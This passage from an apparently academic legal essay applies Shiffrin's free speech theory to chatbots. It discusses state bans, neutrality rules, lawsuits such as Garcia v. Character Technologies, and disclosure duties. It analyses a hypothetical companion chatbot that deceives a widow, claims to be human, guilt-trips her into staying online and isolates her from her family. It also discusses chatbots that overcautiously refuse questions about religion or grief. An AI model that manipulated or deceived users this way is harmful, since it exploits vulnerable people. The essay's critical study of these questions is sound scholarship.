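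*Lamont* gives this approach some support. The government argued that returning a card was only an inconvenience, and Brennan answered that government may neither prohibit nor inhibit people's reading. Neither the Court's opinion nor Brennan's concurrence discussed whether Lamont needed the *Peking Review*. But the postal law singled out mail for its political content, and the Court expressly did not decide how far Congress may go in classifying mail and setting postage. A general tax on electricity would make chatbots more expensive, but it would not raise the problem in *Lamont* because it would not single out political content.

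Chatbots may also be close to necessary for some people. A man who has had a stroke may be unable to put a paragraph together without help, and a teenager whose family forbids questioning its religion may have nobody at home to discuss doubts with. Blasi doubted that most people need the skills of articulate self-presentation that Shiffrin emphasizes. If he is right, most people lose less when a state bans chatbots. But a chatbot might also spread the benefits he thought were so unevenly distributed, by helping inarticulate people say what they mean. Or it might write for them, in which case they wouldn't get practice at expressing themselves.

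### Whether a chatbot can stand in for another thinker

Shiffrin's argument for conversation poses a more serious problem. She says thinkers need other thinkers, and her evidence from solitary confinement concerns the loss of human company. If a chatbot has no mind, a person typing to one is still alone in the relevant sense. The evidence can't show whether a prisoner with a chatbot would fare more like one with a cellmate or one with a notebook.

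Shiffrin gives diaries foundational protection, even though a diary is not another thinker. A chatbot user can therefore make the same claim as a diarist, and can add a reader's interest in information. The chatbot's lack of a mind matters only for interests that depend on the presence of another mind.

A chatbot can serve several of the interests that Shiffrin thinks free speech protects, whether or not it understands its users. People can learn the truth from a chatbot's accurate answer, as they can from a thermometer. A chatbot can also serve the imagination by describing a city without money, or a world in which nobody dies. It can help users examine their own thoughts by restating what they have written more clearly, or by pointing out that Thursday's message contradicts Tuesday's. For this kind of help, the reply needs to respond to what the user wrote and get the reasons right, and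 the user can check both without knowing whether anything understood the message.

An ordinary chatbot is still badly placed to correct a user's self-deception, because it has mostly the user's own account to go on. A man who deceives himself about how often he snaps at his children will probably give the chatbot the same false account, while a friend may have watched him do it for a month.

The interest in being known as an individual, by contrast, requires someone who does the knowing. A woman who tells a chatbot that she is afraid of dying may be helped by putting her fear into words, but if the chatbot has no mind, nobody has learned of her fear. The interests in being recognized and in living among other people who are developing their own minds also require other people. Rehearsing a difficult conversation with a chatbot may make the real one go better, but these interests are met only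 if the real one takes place, and they may suffer if chatbots replace it. If a husband takes all his doubts to a chatbot, his wife also loses his company in thinking about hers.

Shiffrin's theory supports a right to think with a chatbot, but it gives fewer reasons for that right than for a right to talk with a friend. A state ban on chatbots would interfere with perhaps half the interests on her list, and people could still pursue those in other ways, whereas a ban on private conversation would interfere with all of them.

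### A loss of faith under three laws

Suppose Daniel is a deacon in a small town, and his wife, his boss and most of his friends belong to his church. He thinks he has stopped believing in God and has told nobody. For three weeks he writes about it to a chatbot. He begins with the argument that a good God would not allow so much suffering. The chatbot produces the standard replies, and he notices that he does not much care whether they work. Trying to explain why, he writes that he stopped praying the week his brother died. He had thought he was a skeptic, but he now thinks he is mostly angry. His wife knows him no better than before, but he has learned something true about himself.

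The first law bans all chatbots to save electricity. Its wording doesn't refer to religion or thought, and Daniel still has a library and a notebook, so it probably does not ban anything necessary on its face. His main difficulty is that anyone he talked to in town might tell his wife. The ban's effect is much worse than its wording, because it stops everyone from using a chatbot to think about any subject. Shiffrin's effect test requires that the interference be objectionable, and interference this broad seems to be, since the state could save electricity by raising its price instead. If hospitals were losing power, the same ban might pass the test. Saving electricity is an innocent rationale, but if legislators had secretly wanted to keep people like Daniel in church, the ban would fail even if it never changed anyone's mind.

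The second law is a neutrality rule. Étienne Brown (2026), in *Free to Speak, Not to Listen*, imagines a government that forbids companies to sell chatbots unless they can show that the chatbots are not politically biased and reflect diverse viewpoints on controversial issues. Suppose officials decide that the existence of God is a controversial issue. The rule doesn't explicitly ban any subject, and it might lead Daniel to a position he had not considered. Its effect depends on how companies comply. If he asks for the best case against belief and always gets an equally long case for it as well, the rule is a nuisance, though he can skip the second half. If companies make their chatbots refuse religious questions to avoid breaking the rule, he can't have the conversation at all.

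The neutrality rule could have a respectable rationale, since a legislature may sincerely want people to encounter more arguments, but it could also be a pretext for getting the government's own views into every answer. Under Shiffrin's later test, real officials must be able to enforce a restriction without abuse. Even a sincere neutrality rule would have serious difficulty meeting this test, because officials would have to decide which views about God deserve a place and how much space each one gets.

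The third law requires chatbots to withhold detailed instructions for building weapons. It hardly affects Daniel, but it keeps some truths from some users, including curious ones who would never build anything, so Shiffrin's theory still calls for a justification. The state has a good one if its aim is to stop people from acquiring the means to kill, not to change what they believe. The rule should stay narrow, because Shiffrin insists that people remain free to discuss even acts that the law rightly forbids. It could cover the steps for making a bomb, but not the history of bombing or the question of whether violence is ever justified.

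Brown's safety example also covers "dangerous conspiracy theories". That part would be much harder to defend under Shiffrin's theory, because it aims at what people may come to believe. If Daniel asked whether his church had concealed abuse by its clergy, a cautious company might have its chatbot refuse to answer.

### Whether a right to information forbids regulation or requires it

Brown uses his two examples, the safety standard and the neutrality rule, to challenge anyone who opposes AI regulation on behalf of users. Neither law limits what users can ask, so if either violates their freedom of expression, it must do so by keeping information from them. Brown takes his account of the right to information from the philosopher Rubén Marciel, who grounds it in two democratic interests. Citizens need to be well informed to advance their own political views, and they need their fellow citizens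 to be well informed so that those citizens don't support harmful or unjust policies.

Even given these interests, the right to information can be read in two ways, which differ on what the government should do. On a laissez-faire reading, the government respects the right by not interfering, so both laws violate it, although Brown allows that safety might justify the violation. On the other reading, the government has a duty to improve the supply of information, so the right may require the same two laws.

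Shiffrin avoids part of this difficulty. Marciel's second interest gives each citizen a stake in what other people believe, because their beliefs affect how they vote. Under Shiffrin's theory, a government could not restrict what people read in order to improve their votes, because managing their minds to get a result would fail her rationale test, but the theory gives no comparable reason to object to the government opening a library.

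But if thinkers need true beliefs and the company of other developed minds, as Shiffrin holds, they have reason to want good schools and reliable information as well as freedom from censorship. Scanlon raised this worry about public access to the internet, and it applies naturally to a government chatbot. According to *Shiffrin's Thinker-Based Theory of Freedom of Speech* (Bresolin 2026), Shiffrin answers in her 2014 book that constitutional protection mainly forbids interference because courts can define and enforce such limits, while positive measures need legislative design and political agreement. On this view, courts could strike down a ban on chatbots but leave legislators to decide whether to fund a government one.

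That division works when the government only adds something, but less well for the neutrality rule, which tries to improve what users read by restricting what companies may sell. Shiffrin can't dismiss all such rules, because she also sees a danger in private power. Bresolin reports that she concedes the reasons for aiming constitutional protection at the state are weaker where private entities control vast resources. If three companies supplied nearly every chatbot and all three blocked questions about religion, Daniel would be about as badly off as under a state ban. A law requiring them to answer could then serve his interests as a thinker.

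Her theory would then have to weigh a sincere attempt to help users against the danger of letting officials supervise the answers. The rationale test cannot settle this because the rationale is good, so the outcome depends on which effects are objectionable. Brown's difficulty arises again, though for fewer laws. A state could often avoid this difficulty by paying for a public chatbot that answers religious questions, which Daniel would be free to ignore.

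## Chatbots that deceive or manipulate, and the laws that restrict them

A state that censors chatbots may harm their users as thinkers, but so may the companies that make them. Suppose Ruth, a widow of seventy, talks every night with a companion chatbot that always plays the same character, Sam. Sam says that he used to drive trucks in Ohio and that he misses her during the day. When she tries to stop early, she gets a message about how lonely his evening will be. Over a year she gives up her card game and then her sister's Sunday visits. Shiffrin's theory gives the state reasons to protect Ruth from this, as well as reasons to leave her conversations alone.

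### When influence becomes distortion

Shiffrin is concerned with distortive influence over the long term, so one flattering reply to Ruth doesn't count. A year of conversation that changes Ruth's mind about God doesn't count either, if good arguments changed it. But in a footnote to her 2011 article, Shiffrin gives "no foundational protection" to speech that aims to distort and control a thinker's rational grasp of her surroundings. She was explaining why the law may treat beliefs that come from fraud differently from those that come from a speaker's honest mistake.

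Shiffrin offers no test to distinguish distortion from ordinary persuasion, but Sam's messages share the features she objected to in the school's compulsory flag salute in *Barnette*. They arrive every night, Ruth doesn't know that the company has tuned them to keep her online, and they exploit her kindness, since a kind person doesn't leave someone who is lonely. If Ruth learned how the app worked, and that nobody was lonely, she would no longer see a reason to stay, whereas a friend's "I'll miss you" would still be a reason even after she knew everything about the friend.

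But the school meant to instill a belief, while the company may only want her subscription. If its staff find that guilt keeps people online and leave the messages in for that reason, they are controlling her thinking to make money, which seems close enough to what the footnote describes. If they never noticed the pattern, the footnote doesn't clearly apply, and the complaint against them is that they were careless.

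### What Shiffrin counts as a lie

Hatzis (2019), in *Lying, Speech and Impersonal Harm*, quotes Shiffrin's definition of lying from her 2014 book. A speaker lies when she deliberately asserts something she knows she does not believe, in a context that presents it as true and as something she believes. The lie need not deceive anyone, and the statement may turn out to be true. Plays and polite compliments are not lies, because they belong to what Shiffrin calls justified suspended contexts, where the usual presumption of truthfulness is suspended for a good reason and people can tell that it is.

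Shiffrin argues that lies have no free speech value because they do not express the liar's thoughts. Unlike a liar, a sincere bigot shows others what he thinks, and they can answer him. She also thinks that lies give people reason to doubt what others tell them, which everyone has to rely on.

Shiffrin would still limit governments' power to punish lies, because officials could abuse it and fear of punishment could silence honest people. Bresolin reports that she considers strict scrutiny inappropriate for laws against lying and favours "a modified version of intermediate scrutiny". This scrutiny is meant mainly to protect honest speakers, whom a badly drafted law might also cover.

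The Supreme Court protects lies more than Shiffrin would. In *United States v. Alvarez* (2012) it struck down a law that made it a crime to falsely claim a military decoration. According to the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Rereading Alvarez*, the plurality still allowed government to regulate lies that cause "legally cognizable harms", but did not define the term. Shiffrin thinks the law was badly drafted but sees no free speech objection to a milder one. Hatzis objects that she has no evidence that lies weaken trust when they fool nobody. Shiffrin replies that her argument concerns whether people have good reason to trust each other, whether or not they do. Her reply answers his objection as far as the morality of lying is concerned, but a legislature that wants to penalize people for lying should still be able to point to some damage. The dispute matters less for chatbots, because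 often a particular user has believed something false and acted on it.

Shiffrin would also not punish harmless lies people tell about themselves, because she sympathizes with the weakness and insecurity that usually motivate them. Sam's claim to have spent years on the road in Ohio sounds like such a lie, but no insecure person told it, and Ruth believes it.

### Whether a chatbot or its maker can lie

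A chatbot without beliefs cannot lie under Shiffrin's definition, because it has no belief to misreport. But it can't be sincere either, so her argument is hard to use against false output alone. If lies lack free speech value because they don't express anyone's thoughts, a mindless chatbot's true statements lack that value too. Its true and false statements then differ only in what they do for the reader. Shiffrin is more cautious about regulating false statements than about regulating lies, because people make mistakes while they learn. A law against every false answer would probably also lead companies to block hard questions. If a chatbot did have beliefs, it could lie, and its lies would have no better claim to protection than a person's.

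A company can lie through a chatbot more straightforwardly. If it instructs the model to tell Ruth that Sam is human, its staff know this is false and arrange for her to take it as true, much as if they had recorded it on an answering machine. Shiffrin accepts that organizations can misrepresent what they believe. She criticizes the law for letting the ratings agency Standard & Poor's call its ratings objective and independent when it did not believe they were. If the company instead rewarded whatever kept users online, and the claim to be human emerged in training, nobody at the company asserted it. Once users complain and the company leaves the behavior in place, it knowingly lets them believe something false, which is closer to deception than to lying.

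The company might defend Sam as fiction, since nobody accuses an actor of lying, and this is fair as long as the user can tell that Sam is a performance. A boy who asks a pirate character about his ship wants the pirate's answer. But when Ruth asks in earnest whether anyone is there, she is no longer playing along. Shiffrin says that people who are unsure whether a situation calls for politeness or frankness can resolve the doubt by asking, and a chatbot that stays in character takes that option away.

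Saying that everyone knows chatbots make things up would not help the company. Shiffrin rejects a similar defence of puffery, the vague boasts that the law lets advertisers make without believing them. Consumers may know to ignore such boasts, but she thinks the practice serves only sellers, who gain when someone forgets to ignore them.

### Misleading without lying

The philosopher Mary Kate McGowan imagines a parent who, when asked about children, answers, "I have a cat." The statement is true, so it isn't a lie, but it leads the listener to think the speaker has no children. As Bresolin reports, McGowan argues that such a statement misrepresents the speaker's beliefs just as a lie does. Shiffrin must therefore either extend her argument to misleading statements or explain what is special about lies. The objection is pressing for chatbots because the app, asked whether Sam is real, could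 answer, "I'm here every night, aren't I?" A law that only forbade chatbots to claim to be human would not cover that answer, and a company could easily train a chatbot to give answers like it.

Shiffrin partly answers this in her 2019 reply to her critics. She says that responsibility for deception depends on context, because a listener may have reasoned badly from what a speaker said. But she adds that companies have exclusive access to information about their products, which may justify strong duties to make sure customers understand what the companies tell them. This argument applies well to Ruth, who can't inspect how the company trained Sam. It applies less well to McGowan's parent, whose only such advantage over the listener is knowing their own family. The argument in the footnote on distortion doesn't require a lie either. So the argument about lies is less useful against chatbots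 than the arguments about distortion and company duties, although a court can check much more easily whether a sentence is false than whether it is manipulative.

### Private power over thought

Ruth has no First Amendment claim against a private company, but according to Bresolin, Shiffrin believes people deserve moral protection from private as well as state censorship. She thinks the Constitution rightly focuses on the state because of its size and ubiquity, though her concession about powerful private entities covers those that approach a "corporate dictatorship".

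This does not let users sue a large chatbot company under the First Amendment as they could sue a government. Shiffrin similarly holds private universities to the same moral standards as public ones, but acknowledges that some legal arguments about free speech have less force against them. Her concession does support ordinary legislation to protect users' minds, such as consumer protection law, and the weaker protection her theory gives corporate speech removes one obstacle to such legislation.

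Shiffrin's rationale test still applies to such laws. If a state punished a company because its chatbot made users less patriotic, it could not defend the punishment by calling the chatbot manipulative. Officials can label almost any persuasion they dislike as manipulation, so a law should specify which techniques it restricts.

### *Garcia v. Character Technologies* and later suits

Sewell Setzer III, a 14-year-old in Florida, spent months talking to chatbots on Character.AI, an app that offers both fictional characters and ones its users invent. He grew attached to one modelled on Daenerys Targaryen from *Game of Thrones*, and in February 2024 he died by suicide. That October his mother, Megan Garcia, sued Character Technologies, its founders and Google. Her complaint alleged that the company designed the app to make children dependent on it, and that its characters presented themselves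 as real people, including a licensed psychotherapist.

The company asked Judge Anne Conway to dismiss the case, arguing among other things that holding it liable would violate its users' right to receive speech. In May 2025, she ruled that the company could assert that right, but she did not decide whether the chatbots' output was speech. The company had compared its chatbots to films and video games, and she wanted it to explain what the chatbots shared with those media that made them expressive. She let most of the claims proceed, including product liability claims that concerned defects in the app rather than the ideas it conveyed. The parties settled in January 2026, before a jury weighed the evidence.

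In *Garcia*, the company cited its users' interests to defend features that, according to Megan Garcia, had harmed one of them, Sewell. He had an interest in reading what he liked and another in thinking free of distortion, and the company had a financial reason to mention only the first. A court that followed Shiffrin could still let the company argue on behalf of its other users, but it would have to consider both interests.

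Later suits raise different problems. In August 2025 the parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old in California who died by suicide, sued OpenAI over his conversations with ChatGPT. In a federal case described in Law360's *Widow Says Free Speech Can't Shield OpenAI In Shooting Suit*, a widow says that ChatGPT helped a gunman plan a mass shooting at Florida State University. Law360's *Fla. Pastor Sues OpenAI Over ChatGPT Health Advice* reports a man's claim that inaccurate medical advice, often mixed with spiritual guidance, made him delay care until he had a massive pulmonary embolism. Florida's attorney general has also sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. In *Why Regulate Chatbots?*, Calvert (2026) expects that suit to be a model for other plaintiffs and to show lawmakers what they might prohibit.

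As of early December 2026, no court appears to have ruled in these later suits on whether chatbot output is speech. A ruling would affect people other than the companies. Columbia Journalism Review's *Does AI have speech rights?* says the question has implications for the First Amendment protections of journalists who use language models.

Under Shiffrin's theory, the widow's case is mainly about help with a crime, which Shiffrin thinks the state may restrict. It doesn't depend on whether anything distorted the gunman's thinking. The pastor's case looks like a false speech case, unless the spiritual language led him to trust advice he would otherwise have checked. *Garcia* comes closest to Shiffrin's concern with distortion, because the complaint was about how the app affected a boy's mind over months.

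### A duty to disclose that the user is talking to an AI

California's law on companion chatbots, in force since January 2026, requires operators to disclose that a chatbot is artificial if a reasonable user would otherwise take it for a person. They must also remind users they know to be minors of this at least every three hours. Shiffrin's theory supports this duty well. Ruth's interest in being known as an individual can be met only if someone is there to know her, and she can't find that out by herself. With the notice, she learns that the chatbot is artificial and can decide for herself what to do about it.

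The notice differs from the pledge that pupils had to recite, although a company could object that the state is likewise compelling it to speak repeatedly. The school made children profess a conviction in the hope that they would come to hold it, whereas the notice openly states a fact about a product.

A better objection is that the notice may achieve little. Kevin Roose reported in *The New York Times* in 2024 that Sewell knew the Daenerys character was not a person, and that a message above the chats said characters' words were made up. Disclosure corrects a user's false belief about what they are talking to, but they can remain attached to it anyway. Disclosure is therefore an inadequate remedy for manipulation, though still worth having because it is such a small burden.

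The duty to disclose should stay with companies. If the state made Tom announce at the funeral that a chatbot had helped with his eulogy, he would lose some control over what he reveals about his thinking.

### A ban on companion chatbots for minors

In October 2025 Senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal introduced a bill to ban AI companions for minors. Under Shiffrin's theory, a legislature could not defend such a ban simply by saying that children have weaker rights, because she holds that free speech rests on the same foundation for children as for adults. She allows that a person's degree of development may matter in some contexts, and she admits that recent American case law does not entirely agree with her. She thinks the best explanation for schools' limits on what pupils say in class is the ordinary power to regulate the time, place and manner of speech, which applies to adults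 too.

Supporters of a ban can start from the same premise, that children have a full interest in developing their own minds. Children then have at least as much to lose from distortion as adults do, and may well have more, since a twelve-year-old has had little practice at recognizing flattery. A child who spends every evening with a character that has no needs may also get less practice at taking other people's perspectives. These reasons concern the child's own development, so they fit the theory better than a wish to keep children obedient.

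But a ban would stop good conversations along with bad ones. A girl writing a fantasy novel might want to question a chatbot playing her villain, and a boy whose parents forbid religious doubt might have nobody else to ask about his. Companies would have to check users' ages to enforce the ban, which would reduce adults' privacy as well. American courts might also object, since in 2011 the Supreme Court struck down California's ban on selling violent video games to minors.

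Under the theory, a complete ban therefore seems unjustified unless evidence shows that companion chatbots usually distort children's thinking. Evidence that they have harmed some children would not be enough. A state could instead limit late-night use, or forbid sexual role-play with minors and messages that pressure a child to keep chatting. The novelist and the doubter could still talk to chatbots under these rules.

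### Liability for design that fosters dependence

Pressure to stay harms adults too, and a state could make companies pay for harm from designs that foster dependence. Bhardwaj (2026) argues in *AI companies don't want to be legally responsible for their chatbots* that American courts should hold the makers responsible for the harm chatbots cause. Of the three rules, this liability rule deals most directly with distortive influence. It could apply to Sam's messages even if every sentence in them were true, and it would leave Ruth free to keep using the app.

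Dependence is not always distortion, however. People depend on diaries and sisters, and novelists try to write books that readers can't put down. Barthold (2026, *AI and the First Amendment*) argues that AI output is speech, not conduct, and that treating it as speech is clearly better than letting government decide what AI may say. Design liability could give government that control indirectly. A jury might blame a company for users' dependence because it disliked the chatbot's opinions. To avoid such verdicts, companies might have their chatbots refuse to discuss grief or suicide, even with users who badly need to put those thoughts into words.

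Shiffrin shares some of this worry. She considers it illegitimate to ban speech because it might persuade people, and she wants strong proof of causation before the state restricts protected speech for its effects. The rule would respect these limits best if it covered techniques that work regardless of topic. A chatbot's plea not to leave works about as well after a conversation about baseball as after one about death, so penalizing it suppresses neither subject.

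The hard cases are those where the technique is itself an idea. Suppose the app argues that Ruth's sister is selfish, and Ruth stops seeing her. The app's argument might be a reasonable response to what Ruth has said, or it might be the result of training that rewarded cutting users off from their families. Judge Conway's distinction between an app's defects and its ideas does not settle which it is.

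Courts face a similar difficulty with social media. Techdirt's *Federal Court Rules That Blocking Speech Is Protected By The First Amendment* (2026) criticizes a decision from San Jose that protected companies when they block speech but not when they recommend it. Recommending a post can be a judgment about its content as well as a way to keep someone scrolling. In Ruth's case, if the company's records showed that staff had tested the remarks about relatives and kept them because isolated users stayed online longer, she would have a strong claim. Without such evidence, the court would risk punishing the company for an opinion about her sister.
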